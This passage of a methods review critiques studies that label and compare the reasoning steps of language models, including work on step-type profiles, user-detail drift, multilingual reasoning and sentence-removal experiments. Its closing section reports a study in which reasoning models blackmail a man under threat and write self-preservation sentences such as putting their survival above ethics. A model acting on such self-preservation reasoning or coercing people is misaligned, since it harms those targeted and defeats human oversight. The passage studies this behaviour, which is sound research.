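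The evidence for loops as a separate finding is weaker than it looks because all ten of the top-ranked patterns contain an explore step, and the ordinary models hardly explore. GPT-4o wrote an average of 18 tokens of exploration per answer, and Phi-4 wrote three. Patterns containing an explore step could rarely occur in such answers, even without the effect of answer length. A better test would compare what follows explore steps in each group.

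The claim about distillation, in which developers train a smaller model to imitate a larger one's output, has a similar problem. Li and colleagues found that three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 have similar shares to their teacher, and infer that distillation can transfer the structure of reasoning. But the distilled models are no closer to DeepSeek-R1 than unrelated reasoning models are. Half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' shares is the percentage of text that would need another label for the shares to match. Compared with DeepSeek-R1, this is 6% to 7% for the distilled models and 5% to 7% for the three reasoning models from other developers.

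When steps are labeled with Bloom's levels and the problems are mostly easier, two of the distilled models don't match their teacher well. Applying makes up 33% of DeepSeek-R1's steps, but 44% of the steps in its distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion, is closer at 36%.

### Why the tasks have to match

Changing the problems can alter the shares of step types far more than changing the model. By the same measure, 30% of DeepSeek-R1's text on Omni-MATH would need a different label to match its GSM8K profile. For Qwen3-32B with its trace on, the figure is 51%. On Omni-MATH, the two models differ by only 6%.

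The task can also change how two models compare. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B devote nearly the same share of their text to verification on Omni-MATH, but on GSM8K the share is 8% for DeepSeek-R1 and 56% for Qwen3-32B. Li and colleagues suggest that Qwen3-32B checks proportionally more when the calculation itself takes little effort. If the GSM8K shares pool the text of all 50 answers, as the Omni-MATH shares do, a few traces with very long checks could also account for much of the 56%. A study that used only Omni-MATH would have found almost no difference between the two models in their share of verification.

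*ReasoningFlow* provides evidence from beyond mathematics. Lee and colleagues gave five models the same 252 questions: 30 from AIME, a school mathematics competition, 198 graduate-level science questions and 24 debate statements. They recorded which earlier steps each step draws on, then counted each combination of two linked step types and the type of link. For example, a reasoning step linked by "verify" to a planning step means the model is setting out to check something.

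In a plot of each model on each set of questions, the points grouped mainly by task. In debate answers, one plan often leads directly to the next as the model lists its arguments. Mathematics traces contain more chains of deduction, and science traces more often reach the same conclusion again by another route.

The models differed less after training for reasoning. The Jensen–Shannon divergence was 0.083 between two ordinary models, Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, and 0.010 between the reasoning models built from them, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The divergence fell about eightfold, but its square root, the Jensen–Shannon distance, fell only about threefold.

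Short answers may have inflated the larger figure. Qwen2.5-32B averaged 29 steps on the debate questions, or about 700 steps in all, which is a small sample for estimating the frequencies of so many combinations. Lee and colleagues also used only one trace per question, so they could not measure how much a model's traces vary when it answers the same question again. The result concerns linked steps, and the same models might differ more or less on step types alone. Still, the direction of the result is consistent with ThinkARM's finding that reasoning models have similar shares of each step type on the same problems.

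Together, these results show that comparing models requires matched tasks. On Omni-MATH, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B both spend about 3% of their traces on reading. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 spends 22%, so comparing its GSM8K traces with QwQ-32B's Omni-MATH traces would wrongly suggest a sevenfold difference between the models. Both datasets are mathematics, so matching the broad subject isn't enough. The models should answer the same questions, and the result should hold on each set of questions separately.

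### Identifying the model behind a trace

*ReasonOps* seems to show that a trace is easy to attribute to the model that produced it, even if reasoning models have such similar structures. Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on their 44,662 traces, and it identified the source with an AUC of 0.987. AUC is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random trace from the right group than to a random trace from outside it, so 0.5 means guessing. The classifier chose the correct model out of 12 for 79.9% of traces, compared with 8.3% by chance.

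The classifier mostly confused related models. It attributed 41% of the traces from one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to another such model, and it often confused Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each problem's traces were either all in the training data or all in the test data, so the classifier could not rely on memorizing which model had answered which problem.

But the classifier used much more than step types. It received 117 features computed from the labels, including the share of each type in each quarter of the trace, the transitions between types and the lengths of runs. It also received 8,000 features for the words in the opening phrases of the steps. The classifier could therefore recognize a model that habitually writes "let's denote" from those two words, whatever the order of its steps.

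*ReasonOps* reports no result for identifying models from the 117 label features alone. The AUC of 0.987 is therefore evidence that models have recognisable habits of phrasing and structure combined, and it can't be credited to step types. The label features probably carry some information, since Chen and colleagues could usually tell two models apart by counting just four behaviours. Choosing between two models is much easier than choosing among 12, though. (For predicting correct answers, which is a different problem, labels alone did as well as labels and phrases together.)

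The average shares of each step type in *ReasonOps* also differ by model. Kimi models use many constraining steps ("now we need"), while the Claude models and Grok-3-Mini use many grounding steps ("the question is"). The Qwen models have almost identical shares, so these averages would hardly help tell one Qwen model from another.

### People and models on the same problems

The labels come from research on people, but direct comparisons between models and people are rare. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, collected 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud and 450 traces from 15 models, all on the same 30 problems. Ten were story problems with clear solutions, ten asked for a diagnosis and a remedy (one was about a friend who is slow to answer texts), and ten were open-ended cases.

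Their 28 labels, called cognitive elements, include actions such as backtracking and properties such as logical coherence. Several elements can apply to the same words. GPT-4.1 scored each element as absent (0), partly present (1) or present (2), and the researchers adjusted the scores for trace length.

Every element in the human recordings also appeared in the models' traces, and 25 of the 28 were more common there. The three exceptions were context awareness, which scored 22% higher in people; self-awareness, which scored 7.5% higher in people; and spatial organisation, which hardly occurred in either group. Li and colleagues conclude that people and models differ mainly in how they monitor and control their own reasoning. They also note that people leave well-practised steps unsaid when they talk, which would lower most of the human scores.

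Another explanation is that the models got more answers right. The published averages imply that about 38% of the human traces were correct, compared with about 80% of the models'. Correct traces contain more of most elements in both groups, so the overall comparison partly compares failed human attempts with successful model ones. The gaps shrink when only correct traces count:

| Element | People, all | Models, all | People, correct | Models, correct |
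|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.32 | 1.90 | 1.81 | 1.94 |
| Step-by-step order | 1.09 | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.89 |
| Forward reasoning | 1.11 | 1.69 | 1.64 | 1.80 |
| Self-awareness | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Context awareness | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.49 |

Among correct traces, the difference in self-awareness reverses. Context awareness remains higher in people, but by 12% instead of 22%. Correctness is uncertain on this kind of problem because, where a task had no verifiable answer, GPT-4.1 judged responses against an answer written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. This method may have favoured answers that read like a model's.

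Wrong answers are easier to detect from human traces than from model traces. Logical coherence falls from 1.81 in correct human traces to 1.02 in incorrect ones, but by only 0.18 in the models'. A model can write a fluent, consistent trace and still reach the wrong answer. Verification, however, drops from 0.79 in the models' correct traces to 0.21 in their incorrect ones.

People and models also react differently to open-ended problems. People's scores for managing goals and assessing their own abilities are slightly higher on these than on story problems, while the models' scores for both are lower. The models also check their work much less. Li and colleagues link this to training on questions with checkable answers, which is plausible, but this comparison doesn't test it.

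### What accompanies a correct answer

ThinkARM's regression on 500 traces, from five reasoning models, used the length of the trace, the share of each step type and the number of times each transition occurred to predict which answers were correct. The strongest associations all involved exploration:

| Feature | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Explore followed by monitor | +0.41 |
| Explore followed by analyse | +0.31 |
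| Share of explore | −0.54 |
| Explore followed by verify | −0.45 |
| Explore followed by answer | −0.41 |

A coefficient of +0.41 means that the odds of a correct answer are about 1.5 times as high when the feature is one standard deviation higher and all other features stay the same. For the same difference in the share of exploration, the odds are 0.58 times as high. Li and colleagues interpret exploration as a branching point. A tentative idea tends to be followed by a pause or fresh analysis in successful traces, and by a premature check or a jump to an answer in unsuccessful ones.

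The regression gives this story limited support. Fifty features had non-zero coefficients, or one for every ten traces, and Li and colleagues report no test on traces left out of the fit. Traces with more exploration also tend to have more of every transition that starts with exploration, so exploration rarely increases while all other features stay the same.

The contrast between monitor and verify also depends on the labels. In ThinkARM's test, GPT-5 gave the verify label to about one in eight of the sentences that human annotators had labelled monitor. Such an error would count a transition under a feature with a large negative coefficient instead of the one with the largest positive coefficient.

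Zoumpoulidi and colleagues ran a more careful version of this test with Bloom's levels. They kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect traces for each model on each set of problems, 9,132 in total, so that a classifier could not succeed just by recognising a strong model or an easy set. They also tested the classifier on unseen traces. It reached an AUC of 0.613 using length alone and 0.676 with the shares and transitions added. Accuracy rose only from 62.3% to 63.1%.

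The transition most strongly associated with correct answers was from applying to evaluating, which would mean checking a calculation right after doing it. Wrong answers were more common in traces that frequently moved back and forth between analysing and evaluating. They were also more common in longer traces, and the association with length was more than twice as strong as that with any transition.

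In *ReasonOps*, Lee and colleagues tried a much simpler predictor, the share of committal steps minus the share of reflective steps. They classed four of their seven step types as committal (initiating, grounding, inferring and constraining) and three as reflective (qualifying, backtracking and hypothesizing). A problem counted as easy if more than two-thirds of the models solved it, and as hard if fewer than one-third did.

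| | Gap in correct traces | Gap in incorrect traces | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 44.2 points | 7.5 points | 0.76 |
| Hard problems | 30.4 points | 34.9 points | 0.48 |

On easy problems, committal steps make up about 72% of a correct trace and 54% of an incorrect one. On hard problems, correct and incorrect traces hardly differ in this share, and it predicts correctness no better than guessing. A rule such as "a hesitant trace is probably wrong" would therefore fail on hard problems, where a warning is most needed.

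Reflective steps also usually recheck a detail rather than change the approach. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 1,294 instances of backtracking on graduate-level science questions. The reasoning model rechecked a single calculation, fact or claim in 85% of them and abandoned its approach in only 1.6%.

### Difficulty as a common cause

Lee and colleagues suggest that reflection helps on hard problems and hurts on easy ones. The data would look much the same if reflection had no effect. Harder problems can make a model both explore more and fail more often, so exploration and failure can be correlated even if neither causes the other.

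Suppose a model answers 100 easier problems and 100 harder ones. It spends 10% of each trace on exploration for the easier problems and 20% for the harder ones, whether or not it gets the answer right.

| | Share of exploration | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier problems | 10% | 90 | 10 |
| Harder problems | 20% | 40 | 60 |
| Average share of exploration | | 13.1% | 18.6% |

Incorrect traces contain over 40% more exploration on average, even though exploration did not change any answer. A regression that does not control for difficulty would give exploration a negative coefficient, as ThinkARM's regression does.

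ThinkARM's figures make this plausible. Exploration takes up 12% of Qwen3-32B's text on Omni-MATH and 4% on GSM8K, and DeepSeek-R1's share also falls, from 9% to 7%. The regression had no feature for problem difficulty or for the model that wrote the trace. The balancing in the Bloom study removes differences between models and between sets of problems, but some problems within a set are still harder than others.

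*ReasonOps* splits the problems into easy and hard, but this helps only partly. The easy group includes both problems that all 12 models solve and problems that only nine solve. Differences between models also affect the comparison within each group. When nearly all models solve a problem, the incorrect traces come mostly from the few weaker ones. If those models also hesitate more in general, reflection will predict errors on easy problems without causing them. On hard problems, the correct traces come mostly from the stronger models.

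A fairer test compares attempts at the same problem. Lee and colleagues did this for six benchmarks, using the share of backtracking as the only predictor. The AUC averaged 0.59 and ranged from 0.46 on a set of mathematics problems to 0.63 on a broad test of academic subjects. These figures aren't directly comparable with 0.76, because they use a different predictor and include problems of all difficulties. But they suggest that much of a strong association can disappear when the problem is held constant. The attempts still came from all 12 models, so differences between models remain. The next step would be to compare several attempts by one model at one problem.

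Even that comparison would not show the direction of cause. A model that has made a mistake may run into a contradiction and start to backtrack, in which case the error caused the reflection. Lee and colleagues' evidence that hypothesizing helps on hard problems also needs confirmation on new traces. After the overall gap showed nothing, they compared hypothesizing with inferring and found that incorrect traces contained relatively more inferring towards the end. They could have chosen any of 12 pairings of a reflective type with a committal one.

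Changing the reasoning is more informative. In *Cognitive Foundations*, Li and colleagues wrote instructions based on the order of elements in successful traces, such as identifying the relevant facts before building a solution. The five strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on open-ended problems, but the five weakest lost 3.6 points across all problem types. The instructions clearly affected performance, but they also contained detailed advice for each type of problem, and the study compared them only with no instructions, so the gain may not come from the order of the elements.

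### Which models and tasks the findings cover

| Study | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (ThinkARM) | 15, including DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Mathematics |
| Zoumpoulidi and colleagues | 7, from the DeepSeek, Qwen and Phi families | Mathematics, with small tests on logic and word order |
| Lee and colleagues (ReasoningFlow) | 5, three of them reasoning models | Mathematics, science, debate |
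| Lee and colleagues (ReasonOps) | 12, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2.5 | Mathematics, science, code, general knowledge |
| Li and colleagues (Cognitive Foundations) | 18, mostly small or medium-sized open models | Many text tasks, audio, images |

The five studies use many of the same models. All of them include DeepSeek-R1, four also include models distilled from it, and many of the other models are from the Qwen family. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker evidence of a general pattern than it would be if they had used different models. *Cognitive Foundations* counts 18 models, but one of these is a collection of image traces, some of which Gemini and GPT-4.1 refined from templates.

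Most of these models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was among the strongest by late 2026. Mathematics is the most common subject because its answers are easy to check, while open-ended problems make up less than 2% of the main collection in *Cognitive Foundations*. The general progression from reading to checking is most likely to hold for newer models, since it appears under two label sets. The exact shares of each step type are a poor guide to newer models, because Qwen3-32B's shares changed considerably between two sets of mathematics problems.

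## Comparing the same question under different prompts

A prompt comparison keeps the model and the question fixed and changes only the text around the question, so neither the model nor the difficulty of the problem can explain a difference between conditions. But two runs of the same prompt also differ, so the researcher has to show that the difference between prompts is larger than chance variation would produce.

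### The design

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a user's occupation changes a model's advice. The table shows four conditions, with examples of the text that Fang and colleagues put before each question in DRIFTLENS.

| Condition | Added text | Expected distance from an unchanged run |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged prompt | None | The noise floor |
| Change that should have no effect | "Okay." | Near the noise floor |
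| Change under study | "I am a teacher." | Unknown |
| Change that should have a large effect | Several sentences about the death of a spouse | Well above the noise floor |

The second and fourth conditions test the measure itself. If adding "Okay." raises the distance as much as adding "I am a teacher." does, the measure responds to any change in the prompt. If mentioning a bereavement doesn't raise the distance, the measure is not sensitive enough, and finding no effect of occupation would be weak evidence that there is none.

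Every question should appear in every condition, with several traces each time. For each question, let *U* be the average distance between two traces from the unchanged prompt, *C* the average distance between two traces from the changed prompt, and *B* the average distance between one trace of each kind. The obvious estimate of the effect is *B* − *U*. But a change that only makes the traces more varied also raises *B*, so a safer estimate is

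*B* − (*U* + *C*)/2.

With hypothetical values of *U* = 0.40, *B* = 0.47 and *C* = 0.52, the first estimate is 0.07 and the second is 0.01, so nearly all of the apparent shift comes from extra variety.

More traces per question help less than more questions. Let *σ*_q be the standard deviation of the true effect across questions, and *σ*_s the sampling noise when each condition has one trace per question. With *Q* questions and *m* traces per condition, the standard error of the average effect is roughly

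√((*σ*_q² + *σ*_s²/*m*)/*Q*).

If *σ*_q is 0.10 and *σ*_s is 0.20, 100 questions with four traces each give a standard error of 0.014. Using 16 traces per question lowers it to 0.011. Using 400 questions instead requires the same number of generated texts and lowers it to 0.007.

### The DRIFTLENS experiment

Chat assistants with a memory feature store facts about a user and add them to later prompts. Fang and colleagues wanted to know whether such facts change the reasoning on questions where they should make no difference. They took candidate questions from seven public collections on careers, ethics, health, money, law and daily life. A language model removed questions that had a factual answer or depended on who was asking, and human annotators judged the rest. In one test, the annotators read descriptions of two people, such as a tenured professor and a part-time college teacher, and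 judged whether both would answer the question the same way. The final set contains the 422 questions on which all the annotators agreed.

The added details covered ten attributes: gender, trans status, sexual orientation, age, occupation, appearance, disability, education, physical traits and socioeconomic status. Each detail was a single line before the question, such as "I have a distinctive nose." The model had to write its reasoning as numbered steps, and the labeller assigned each step one of 11 kinds of value, grouped under the four broad categories. Fang and colleagues then measured the distance between the model's answers to the same question with and without the detail.

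The controls gave the expected results on both models. The table shows how far each kind of text raised the scores above the noise floor.

| Model | Added text | Warping score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Meaningless prefix | +11.3% (not significant) | +9.5% (not significant) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Major life event | +77.8% | +51.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | Meaningless prefix | +2.0% (not significant) | +1.4% (not significant) |
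| Qwen3-4B | Major life event | +23.2% | +17.8% |

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ten user attributes raised the warping score by about 30% to 50%, which placed them between the two controls. The main experiment added GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-R1, and every attribute had a significant effect on all four models. Trans status and disability usually ranked among the three largest effects, while age and education tended to rank lower.

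To compare models, Fang and colleagues standardise the effect:

effect = (treated mean − noise mean) / noise standard deviation.

In an invented example, the noise mean is 0.40, the noise standard deviation is 0.10 and the treated mean is 0.47. The effect is (0.47 − 0.40)/0.10 = 0.7. If the noise is normally distributed, about 24% of comparisons between two runs of the unchanged prompt would exceed 0.47. An effect of this size is easy to detect over hundreds of questions, but it is too small to show whether a user detail changed one particular answer.

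The standardised effects were 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B and 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B. The details didn't necessarily move the first two models twice as far, because a model whose answers vary less from question to question and run to run can have a larger standardised effect for the same shift. For example, a rise of 0.07 gives an effect of 0.70 when the noise standard deviation is 0.10, but 0.35 when it is 0.20. The raw difference is therefore worth reporting too.

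### What a positive result shows

The experiment provides good evidence that a line about the user changes the labels more than a meaningless prefix does. The evidence that the user's identity causes this is weaker, because the lines about the user are also longer than the prefixes and have a meaning. A better control would be an irrelevant sentence such as "The library closes at six on Fridays". If it changed the labels as much as "I am a teacher", the models would be reacting to any irrelevant sentence.

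Length may also affect the ranking of the attributes. Two of the four lines for trans status are 18 and 19 words long, while none of the six lines for age has more than five words. The trans status lines also include "I am cisgender", and the disability lines include "I do not have a disability". The average for an attribute therefore measures the effect of mentioning it, and doesn't show that trans or disabled users receive different reasoning from others. A researcher could test for such a difference by comparing the answers to "I am cisgender" with the answers to "I am transgender".

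The labeller could also cause the difference. A model that receives a personal detail often repeats it, and a step that begins "Considering that the user is a teacher" might get a different label even if the rest of the step is the same. One can test this by adding such a clause to traces from the unchanged prompt and labelling them again. Any change in the labels would come from the labeller alone.

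One of the paper's examples shows how a doubtful label can create drift. The user asks how to tactfully advise a balding man to shave off the rest of his hair, and the added detail is a distinctive nose. Without the detail, the labeller puts all three steps under cultural respect and tradition. With it, the first step mentions the nose but keeps its label. The warping score of 1/3 comes from the only label that changes, on a step about "personal style and confidence" that the labeller put under social equity and justice.

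Even a real change of path may be appropriate. Fang and colleagues had three annotators check whether each detail was irrelevant to its question, and removed the 13% of cases in which it might matter. But the annotators judged whether a correct answer was possible without the detail, and a detail can be unnecessary in that sense and still be relevant. An adviser can discuss leaving a job without knowing about the asker's finances, yet "I am financially unstable" is a good reason to give more weight to security. However, Fang and colleagues report that human raters found the affected answers less helpful and more often distracted. They describe the drift itself as a risk signal that needs follow-up, rather than direct evidence of harm.

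### Training the drift away

Fang and colleagues then tried two methods to reduce the drift in three small models. The first was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote four answers to a question with an irrelevant detail. Each answer earned points for the required format and lost more points the further its label sequence was from a reference sequence, measured by warping distance. Training then made the higher-scoring answers more likely. The second method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of answers to train the model to prefer the one that was helpful, undistracted by the detail and explicit that the detail was irrelevant.

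Both methods lowered the warping score in all three models. The table shows the version with the lowest score for each model, with values before and after training.

| Model and method | Warping score | General knowledge | School mathematics | Following every instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, DPO with added general preference data | 0.242 → 0.204 | 94.2% → 95.2% | 93.9% → 95.0% | 52.9% → 46.8% |
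| Phi-4-mini, GRPO | 0.249 → 0.215 | 90.9% → 90.9% | 83.4% → 81.1% | 28.7% → 26.1% |
| Gemma2-2B, GRPO with both distance scores | 0.309 → 0.186 | 55.3% → 50.0% | 44.9% → 50.8% | 19.0% → 17.9% |

All three models became worse at following every instruction in a prompt, and the other drawbacks varied. Some of the smaller changes may be noise, since Fang and colleagues found that scores varied between evaluation runs, especially for general knowledge.

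A lower warping score also didn't guarantee less distraction. After GRPO, Phi-4-mini's warping score fell, but the share of its answers that human raters judged free of distraction also fell, by 15 percentage points. DPO raised that share for all three models, by 3 to 12 points.

One explanation is that training made the answers more uniform in general. On Qwen3-4B, rewarding a low warping distance alone lowered the score only from 0.242 to 0.239. Adding the format reward, which is unrelated to user details, lowered it to 0.229. These scores are also raw, so a model that varies less between any two runs would score lower even if it were just as sensitive to the user. Measuring a new noise floor for each trained model would distinguish general uniformity from reduced sensitivity to the user.

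In another printed example, the labels return to the original after training, but the reasoning text does not. A user asks whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbour if her African children were adopted. Without a user detail, the model answers that it may have been inappropriate. When the user adds "I describe myself as conventionally attractive", the untrained model answers that it was not necessarily wrong, and all three labels change, giving a warping score of 1. After training, the labels and the verdict match the original, so the score is 0. But the trained model's reasoning includes speculation that an attractive user "may have felt a need to assess the neighbor's family dynamics", although the untrained model's reasoning never mentioned the user's looks.

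### Worked examples in the prompt

Other prompt changes are meant to affect the reasoning. A common one is to show the model a few solved problems before the real question. *Mapping the Minds of LLMs* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared three styles of example. Minimal examples gave only a problem and its answer, concise ones added a short human-written solution, and explanatory ones contained a long trace written by a reasoning model, with exploration and checking. The test questions came from the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond, with the answer options removed.

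A language model grouped the paragraphs of each trace into steps and judged which earlier steps supported or contradicted later ones. The branching ratio is the share of steps linked to more than one later step. Linearity is the share of steps with at most two links in total.

| Model | Examples | Accuracy | Branching ratio | Linearity | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | None | 44.5% | 0.56 | 0.74 | 11.6 |
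| | Concise | 41.2% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 8.6 |
| | Explanatory | 32.7% | 0.24 | 0.93 | 10.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 56.2% | 0.84 | 0.44 | 19.0 |
| | Concise | 53.7% | 0.53 | 0.77 | 15.6 |
| | Explanatory | 50.1% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 18.0 |

Examples made the traces more linear and the answers less accurate, and a third model showed the same pattern. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models imitate the structure of the examples. That fits the results with concise examples, but the explanatory examples contained a lot of exploration and checking and still produced the least branching. Shorter traces don't explain the pattern either, because Qwen3-32B wrote almost as many steps with explanatory examples as with none.

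The reported correlation between branching and accuracy is 0.67. Correlating the averages for three models under three prompts gives the same figure, so it seems to be based on only nine points. These points are not independent, because each model supplies three of them. Larger models both branch more and answer more accurately, which accounts for part of the correlation. Comparing branching and non-branching traces for the same question would be more informative.

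The study used greedy decoding and did not repeat runs to measure noise. A drop in branching from 0.84 to 0.28 over a whole benchmark is probably too large to be noise, but its cause is less clear. A control with unrelated text of the same length as the examples would show whether the models react to the solved problems or to the longer prompt.

### The same question in another language

Translating a question seems to be another way to vary only the prompt, since it should leave the problem unchanged. In *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026) asked six models the same questions in seven languages and compared pairs of traces that both reached the correct answer. They used embeddings to compare the meaning of the steps instead of assigning step types.

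Embeddings create a problem of their own, because two sentences with the same meaning get more similar embeddings in some pairs of languages than in others. Sun and colleagues therefore rescaled each similarity *c* for each language pair:

(*c* − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is the average similarity between sentences from unrelated questions, and the ceiling is a high value among the similarities between sentences and their own translations. In every language pair, 0 then means "unrelated" and 1 means "as close as a translation", but scores in between may still not be comparable across pairs.

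In their most useful control, Sun and colleagues reworded each question in English for two of the models and compared the two English traces. For 272 of 337 questions, these were more similar to each other than the original English trace was to the traces in other languages. The average gap in similarity was 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Changing the language therefore has an effect beyond that of rewording the question. They did not run identical prompts repeatedly, so it remains unknown how much of the difference between the two English traces is due to chance.

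Researchers can use step types to compare traces in different languages without comparing their meanings. *What Makes Good Multilingual Reasoning?* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2026) uses eight step types to compare traces in nine languages with their English counterparts. It measures similarity with Smith–Waterman alignment, which finds the best-matching stretch of two sequences and ignores the rest. Each match adds 2 points, each mismatch or gap subtracts 1, and the total is divided by twice the length of the shorter sequence. For example, R P C K A and R C K A have four matches and one gap, which gives (8 − 1)/8 = 0.875. The score favours short sequences, since a trace with only one step scores 1 against any trace that contains the same step type.

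Traces with a more English-like structure were more often correct, especially on hard competition problems. But when Ki and colleagues generated 32 traces per question and picked the one closest to the English structure, accuracy on those problems was not significantly better than with a random choice. On easier problems, more self-checking was associated with slightly higher accuracy in English but lower accuracy in Swahili and Telugu. As with exploration on hard problems, difficulty with those two languages could explain both the checking and the errors.

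A model can also read a question in one language and reason in another. In *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025) used an instruction and a translated opening phrase to make QwQ-32B reason about the same school mathematics problems either in English or in the language of the question, with four runs of each. They used GPT-4o-mini to count subgoals, verification, backtracking and backward chaining, and all four were more common in the English traces. These are counts per trace, so differences in length could account for part of the gap.

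The labeller may also recognise these behaviours more easily in English. Saji and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini's labels with those of native speakers on 30 examples each in Hindi and Malayalam, and found kappas between 0.52 and 0.69. They didn't do this for English, so part of the gap could come from the labeller missing behaviours in the other languages.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability*, labelled 10.3 million reasoning steps in five languages, written under 1,250 system prompts (general instructions that come before the user's question). In Hindi, 31.6% of steps fitted none of the eight step types, compared with 19.8% in English. They suggest that the models had seen fewer examples of structured reasoning in Hindi. But Qwen3-14B, which assigned the labels, may also be worse at Hindi. It agreed with a larger model on only 58% of labels overall,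 a kappa of 0.53. A separate kappa for each language would help to decide between the two explanations.

Their results also show why researchers should check the language of the trace itself. When the question was in Hindi, only 41% of the steps were in Hindi under randomly assembled system prompts, and 26% were in English. After an automatic search for better system prompts, the Hindi share rose to 71%. Grouping traces by the language of the question would therefore mix several languages in one condition, in proportions that vary with the system prompt.

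Finally, a translated question may no longer be the same question. Saji and colleagues describe a Hindi problem that asks how many hours a man spends writing if he exchanges two letters a week with each of three pen pals. Reasoning in Hindi, the model counted six letters a week and correctly answered three hours. Reasoning in English, it mistranslated the sentence as two letters a week in total and answered two hours. Errors can also enter before the model sees the question. The benchmark of easier problems that Ki and colleagues used is a corrected version of an older one, and the corrections changed 15.8% of the questions. A bilingual reader should check a sample of the questions, and of the model's restatements of them, before anyone attributes a difference in steps to the language.

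## Comparing behaviour before and after an intervention

Researchers can change the prompt before the model writes its first step. They can also intervene later by editing the trace, altering the model's internal calculations while it writes, or training the model further.

| Where researchers intervene | What stays fixed | Which labels can respond |
|---|---|---|
| The trace | The question, the model and all text before the edit | Only those after the edit |
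| The activations (numbers the model computes at each token) | The question and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Those of any step written while the change is active |
| The training | The test questions and the sampling settings | All of them, along with the length of the trace |

Editing the trace allows the cleanest comparison, since continuations from the same point with and without the edit can differ only because of the edit and chance. Further training changes the model's weights, and any of those changes could explain a new sequence of steps.

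### Replacing one sentence at a time

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence in a trace affects the final answer. They ran a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 ten times on each of 1,000 mathematics problems. They then picked 10 hard problems that it solved 25% to 75% of the time, since no sentence could make much difference on a problem the model always solved. For each problem they took one correct and one incorrect trace, giving 20 traces averaging 144 sentences. A language model assigned each sentence one of eight types, including plan generation, fact retrieval, active computation and uncertainty management (which covers backtracking).

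The method has four steps for each sentence *S*ᵢ:

1. Keep the trace up to the sentence before *S*ᵢ and let the model continue to an answer 100 times. Each continuation starts with a new sentence, *T*ᵢ.
2. Keep the trace up to and including *S*ᵢ, and again let the model continue 100 times.
3. From the continuations without *S*ᵢ, discard those in which *T*ᵢ means nearly the same as *S*ᵢ. The embeddings of the two sentences must be less similar than the median pair in the data.
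4. Measure how far apart the two distributions of answers are:

importance(*S*ᵢ) = KL( *p*(answer | *T*ᵢ differs from *S*ᵢ) ‖ *p*(answer | *S*ᵢ) ).

Suppose the model answers 84 in 90% of continuations with the sentence and 82 in the rest, while replacing it with a sentence with a different meaning leads to an even split. The divergence is 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.1) = 0.74 bits. If half of the replacements only reworded the original and the researchers kept them, the measured split without the sentence would be 70% to 30%. The divergence would fall to 0.22 bits, and an important sentence would seem fairly unimportant.

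Sentences that stated a plan or managed uncertainty were more important on average than those that recalled facts or did calculations. An older, forced-answer method ranks calculations as most important. It stops the trace after each sentence, adds a phrase that makes the model answer at once, and compares the answers before and after the sentence.

The rankings can differ, for example, on the problem of finding how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, but the correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary. Suppose the model then proposes to check this by converting the number to decimal. If it had to answer immediately, it would probably still answer 20, since it hasn't converted anything yet. The forced answer would change only during the conversion, so all of the change would be attributed to those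 steps. With full continuations, the change is attributed to the proposal, because the conversion usually follows it. Removing a line of the conversion would have little effect, because the model would write it again.

Sampling noise also raises the importance scores. With five equally likely answers, the divergence for a sentence with no effect would average about 0.06 bits, or about 0.18 bits if the filter left only 20 continuations in one sample. The filter removes the most continuations for predictable sentences, and calculations are probably among the most predictable. This bias would inflate the scores of calculations, so it can't explain why plans scored higher. Position might explain part of the gap, since an early sentence can influence more of the trace. A stricter test would compare plans and calculations that occur equally far into a trace.

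The same continuations can show how a step affects later ones. Bogdan and colleagues calculated how much more often a later sentence, or one with the same meaning, appeared when *S*ᵢ was present. Counting step types instead of meanings would show, for example, whether a planning step leads to more checking steps.

### When removed content comes back

A model can undo the removal of a sentence by expressing the same idea later. *Thought Branches* therefore repeated the removal until the idea stopped reappearing. The paper tested four reasoning models in a scenario where a model under threat can blackmail a man called Kyle over an affair. For each model, it took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence. Mathematical step types would have been little use here, so it defined six others: situation assessment, urgency and time, leverage identification, plan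 generation, self-preservation and action execution.

They call the number of removals needed a sentence's resilience. Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four removals. They then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returned. Self-preservation sentences had almost no effect on the outcome (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), while plans had a clearly larger effect. The original measure had shown little difference between sentence types.

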